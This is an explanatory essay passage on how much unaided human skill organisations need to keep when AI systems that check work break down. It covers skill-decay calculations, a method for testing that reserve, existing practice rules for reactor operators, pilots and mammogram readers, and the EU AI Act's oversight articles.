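In Gan and Gan's example, the floor is a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first counts four periods after the failure, so existing skill must cover four periods. An organisation that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it meets the floor only in the first period. To still be at 1 in the fourth period, it has to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, the starting level needed is the floor divided by rⁿ⁻¹, where r is the share of skill kept each period and n is the number of periods people must cover.

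A team that must catch 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate therefore needs to be able to catch about 96% on the day the AI fails. If it could catch only 90% that day, its catch rate would fall to about 81% by the fourth period.

The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to arrive, if the breakdown will be short, or if people regain their skill while doing the work by hand. The recovery of the three radiologists in the lung study gives some hope that they can, but those were senior doctors relearning a skill. A hospital whose younger staff have never read images without AI would have to wait for them to learn from the beginning, which takes years in breast screening.

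### A way to test the reserve

Gan and Gan propose measurements that an organisation could use to work out its own numbers, but they have not yet tried the method in a workplace.

1. Name the error that people must catch, and what they will still have to go on when the AI is missing. "Reviewers can check the code" is too vague. "Reviewers can find a change that silently drops records, with the test suite but without the AI reviewer" is something a team can test.
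2. Set the share of these errors that people must catch, the false-alarm rate they may have, and how quickly they must decide.
3. Collect new cases with answers that independent experts have settled. Where real errors are too rare, plant known ones in work that is otherwise sound. The cases should resemble those a failure would bring. If the AI is likely to fail because the work has changed, people will face unfamiliar cases, and a test on familiar ones will flatter them.
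4. Have the same people judge comparable cases with and without the AI, and score the AI by itself. Count false alarms as well as misses.
5. Repeat the test at intervals, starting before the AI arrives if possible. Record the unaided work that each person actually does, since job titles and hours of training courses don't show who has practised.
6. Find out how long it takes to repair the AI, train someone or bring in outside help. Then calculate the starting level of skill and rehearse a breakdown of that length.

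Planted errors test only whether people can find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A team should also test each role separately. Gan and Gan point to the machine-learning conference ICLR, where submissions rose about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh reviewers' conflicting reports, rose only 32%. A screening service could likewise have plenty of capable readers but too few people who can judge between them when they disagree.

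Small tests are imprecise. With 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for a team that catches half of the errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. Its measured d′ could easily fall between 1.2 and 2.1, which is equivalent to catching between 31% and 69% of errors at that false-alarm rate. Using 400 error-free cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error to 0.16 and narrows the range to 38% to 62%. The extra cases help because 100 error-free cases produce only about five false alarms, too few to estimate the rate well.

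A test of 100 and 100 can therefore show that a team that catches half the errors is far from a 90% target, but it can't detect the team's loss of skill over a single period of the illustration. By a rough calculation, about 40 similar reviewers would each have to take the test twice before that loss could barely be distinguished from chance. A manager who wants to know whether skill is fading should wait longer between tests or pool many people's results, and shouldn't judge an individual on one bad score.

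Regression to the mean also makes skill appear to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using the score on one half to correct for chance in the other. To find out whether the AI caused a decline, they suggest introducing it to teams in a random order and comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting for it. The Polish colonoscopy study did not make this comparison.

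The AI needs retesting too. If its d′ falls on cases drawn from current work, it is losing accuracy, perhaps before anyone has reported a fault. The reserve calculation applies only once people recognise that the AI has failed, so an organisation that tests its staff every year but never tests its AI could have an excellent reserve and not know when to use it.

### What can replace human skill in reserve

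People are one safeguard among several, and for some work the cheapest answer is a different one.

A second automated check can take over when the first fails, provided the two don't fail together. Two language models may make many of the same mistakes, and a reviewer and a model that use the same faulty reference will both go wrong. An organisation can test a backup the same way it tests people, by scoring it on cases the main AI got wrong.

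An organisation can also catch more errors with the same skill by accepting more false alarms. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% during a breakdown lifts detection from 50.0% to 78.9% for the intermediate organisation, and from 21.5% to 50.6% for the one with the best checker. It also halves the skill needed for a 90% target. Whether the higher rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A software team can send four times as many sound changes for a second look, but a screening service would have to call back 200 of every 1,000 healthy women instead of 50.

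A team that can hold back all its work while the AI is down lets no errors through. Breast screening can usually wait a few days for a repair, but a scan for a head injury or the response to an attack on a computer network can't. A screening service therefore needs little unaided skill in reserve for short outages. Its reasons for keeping readers in practice are that the AI misses some cancers even when it is working and that its performance may drift unnoticed.

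Whether to keep a skill or design around its loss should probably depend on how many of the AI's errors people correct. If measurements show that they correct a useful share, the skill is worth keeping for everyday work, because a good design makes use of the differences between people and AI. If they correct almost none, the only remaining reasons to practise are breakdowns and drift. An organisation should then ask whether it could stop, wait or switch to a backup in those cases. If it could, hours of rehearsal would be hard to justify. Otherwise, it needs to set a minimum level of unaided skill and test whether people meet it.

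### Rules that already require practice

Some professions decided how much practice to require long before modern AI. In the United States, operators of nuclear power reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active, and only shifts in a crew position that requires a licence count, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Watching colleagues therefore doesn't count. The minimum comes to 56 to 60 hours a quarter, roughly a tenth of a full-time job. Gan and Gan add that anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

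Airline pilots have a lighter rule. The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* lets a pilot serve on a type of aircraft only if they have made three takeoffs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who misses this requirement must requalify under a check airman, an examiner who is also a pilot. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, the session must include an engine failure during takeoff and an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline is allowed to land in.

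Three landings help maintain a pilot's manual flying skills, but they do much less for the ability to diagnose a failure or decide what to do next. Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator and found that these two skills had weakened the most. The reactor rules fit the problem better because they combine ordinary work, rehearsed emergencies and a test.

Regulators also have to know whether the practice happens. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged American airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, as Gan and Gan report.

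In British breast screening, Public Health England expected arbiters to read more than 5,000 women's mammograms a year, in guidance that has since been withdrawn. NHS readers also take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they judge sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and see how they compare with their colleagues. If readers judge these sets without AI, the exercise is close to the periodic test that Gan and Gan recommend. One set is too small to measure an individual's skill precisely, but results pooled across the service could show whether unaided detection is declining.

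A minimum number of readings protects skill less once AI arrives, because a reader can look at 5,000 mammograms that AI has already scored as low risk and get little practice at searching for themselves. Replacing the second reader with AI would also reduce the number of readings available. If the readers at one service each read 8,000 mammograms a year, the 46% cut that Kelly and colleagues estimated would leave each of them with about 4,300. The service would have to lower the minimum or spread the work over fewer readers, which would leave it with fewer people to choose future arbiters from.

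None of these rules includes a measure of how many errors the required practice enables people to catch. Gan and Gan would keep the three parts of the reactor system (a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return) but base the minimum on the detection target instead of on hours.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk AI system between the company that provides it and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer.

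*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. For AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

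The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of an AI system to supply overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Complying with the EU AI Act can therefore cause the kind of interruption for which an organisation needs a reserve of unaided skill.

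Neither article specifies what competence is necessary. They don't set a share of errors that an overseer must be able to catch, require a test with or without the AI, or set a minimum amount of practice. As Gan and Gan observe, the Act also does not specify how people are to stay competent when the AI does the routine work. A hospital could appoint experienced radiologists, send them on a course about automation bias and have a good claim to have complied, without learning whether they still find the cancers its AI misses.

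An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

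Many systems will be exempt from the oversight rules for longer. The rules will cover high-risk systems already in use when they start to apply only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit the design duties in Article 14 where other product law protects people equally well, but it can't use this power to limit the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers.

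Technical standards could still set more precise requirements, as could the guidelines that the Commission has to issue on both articles. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published by then. It covers quality management in the companies that provide AI, and the others were still in development.
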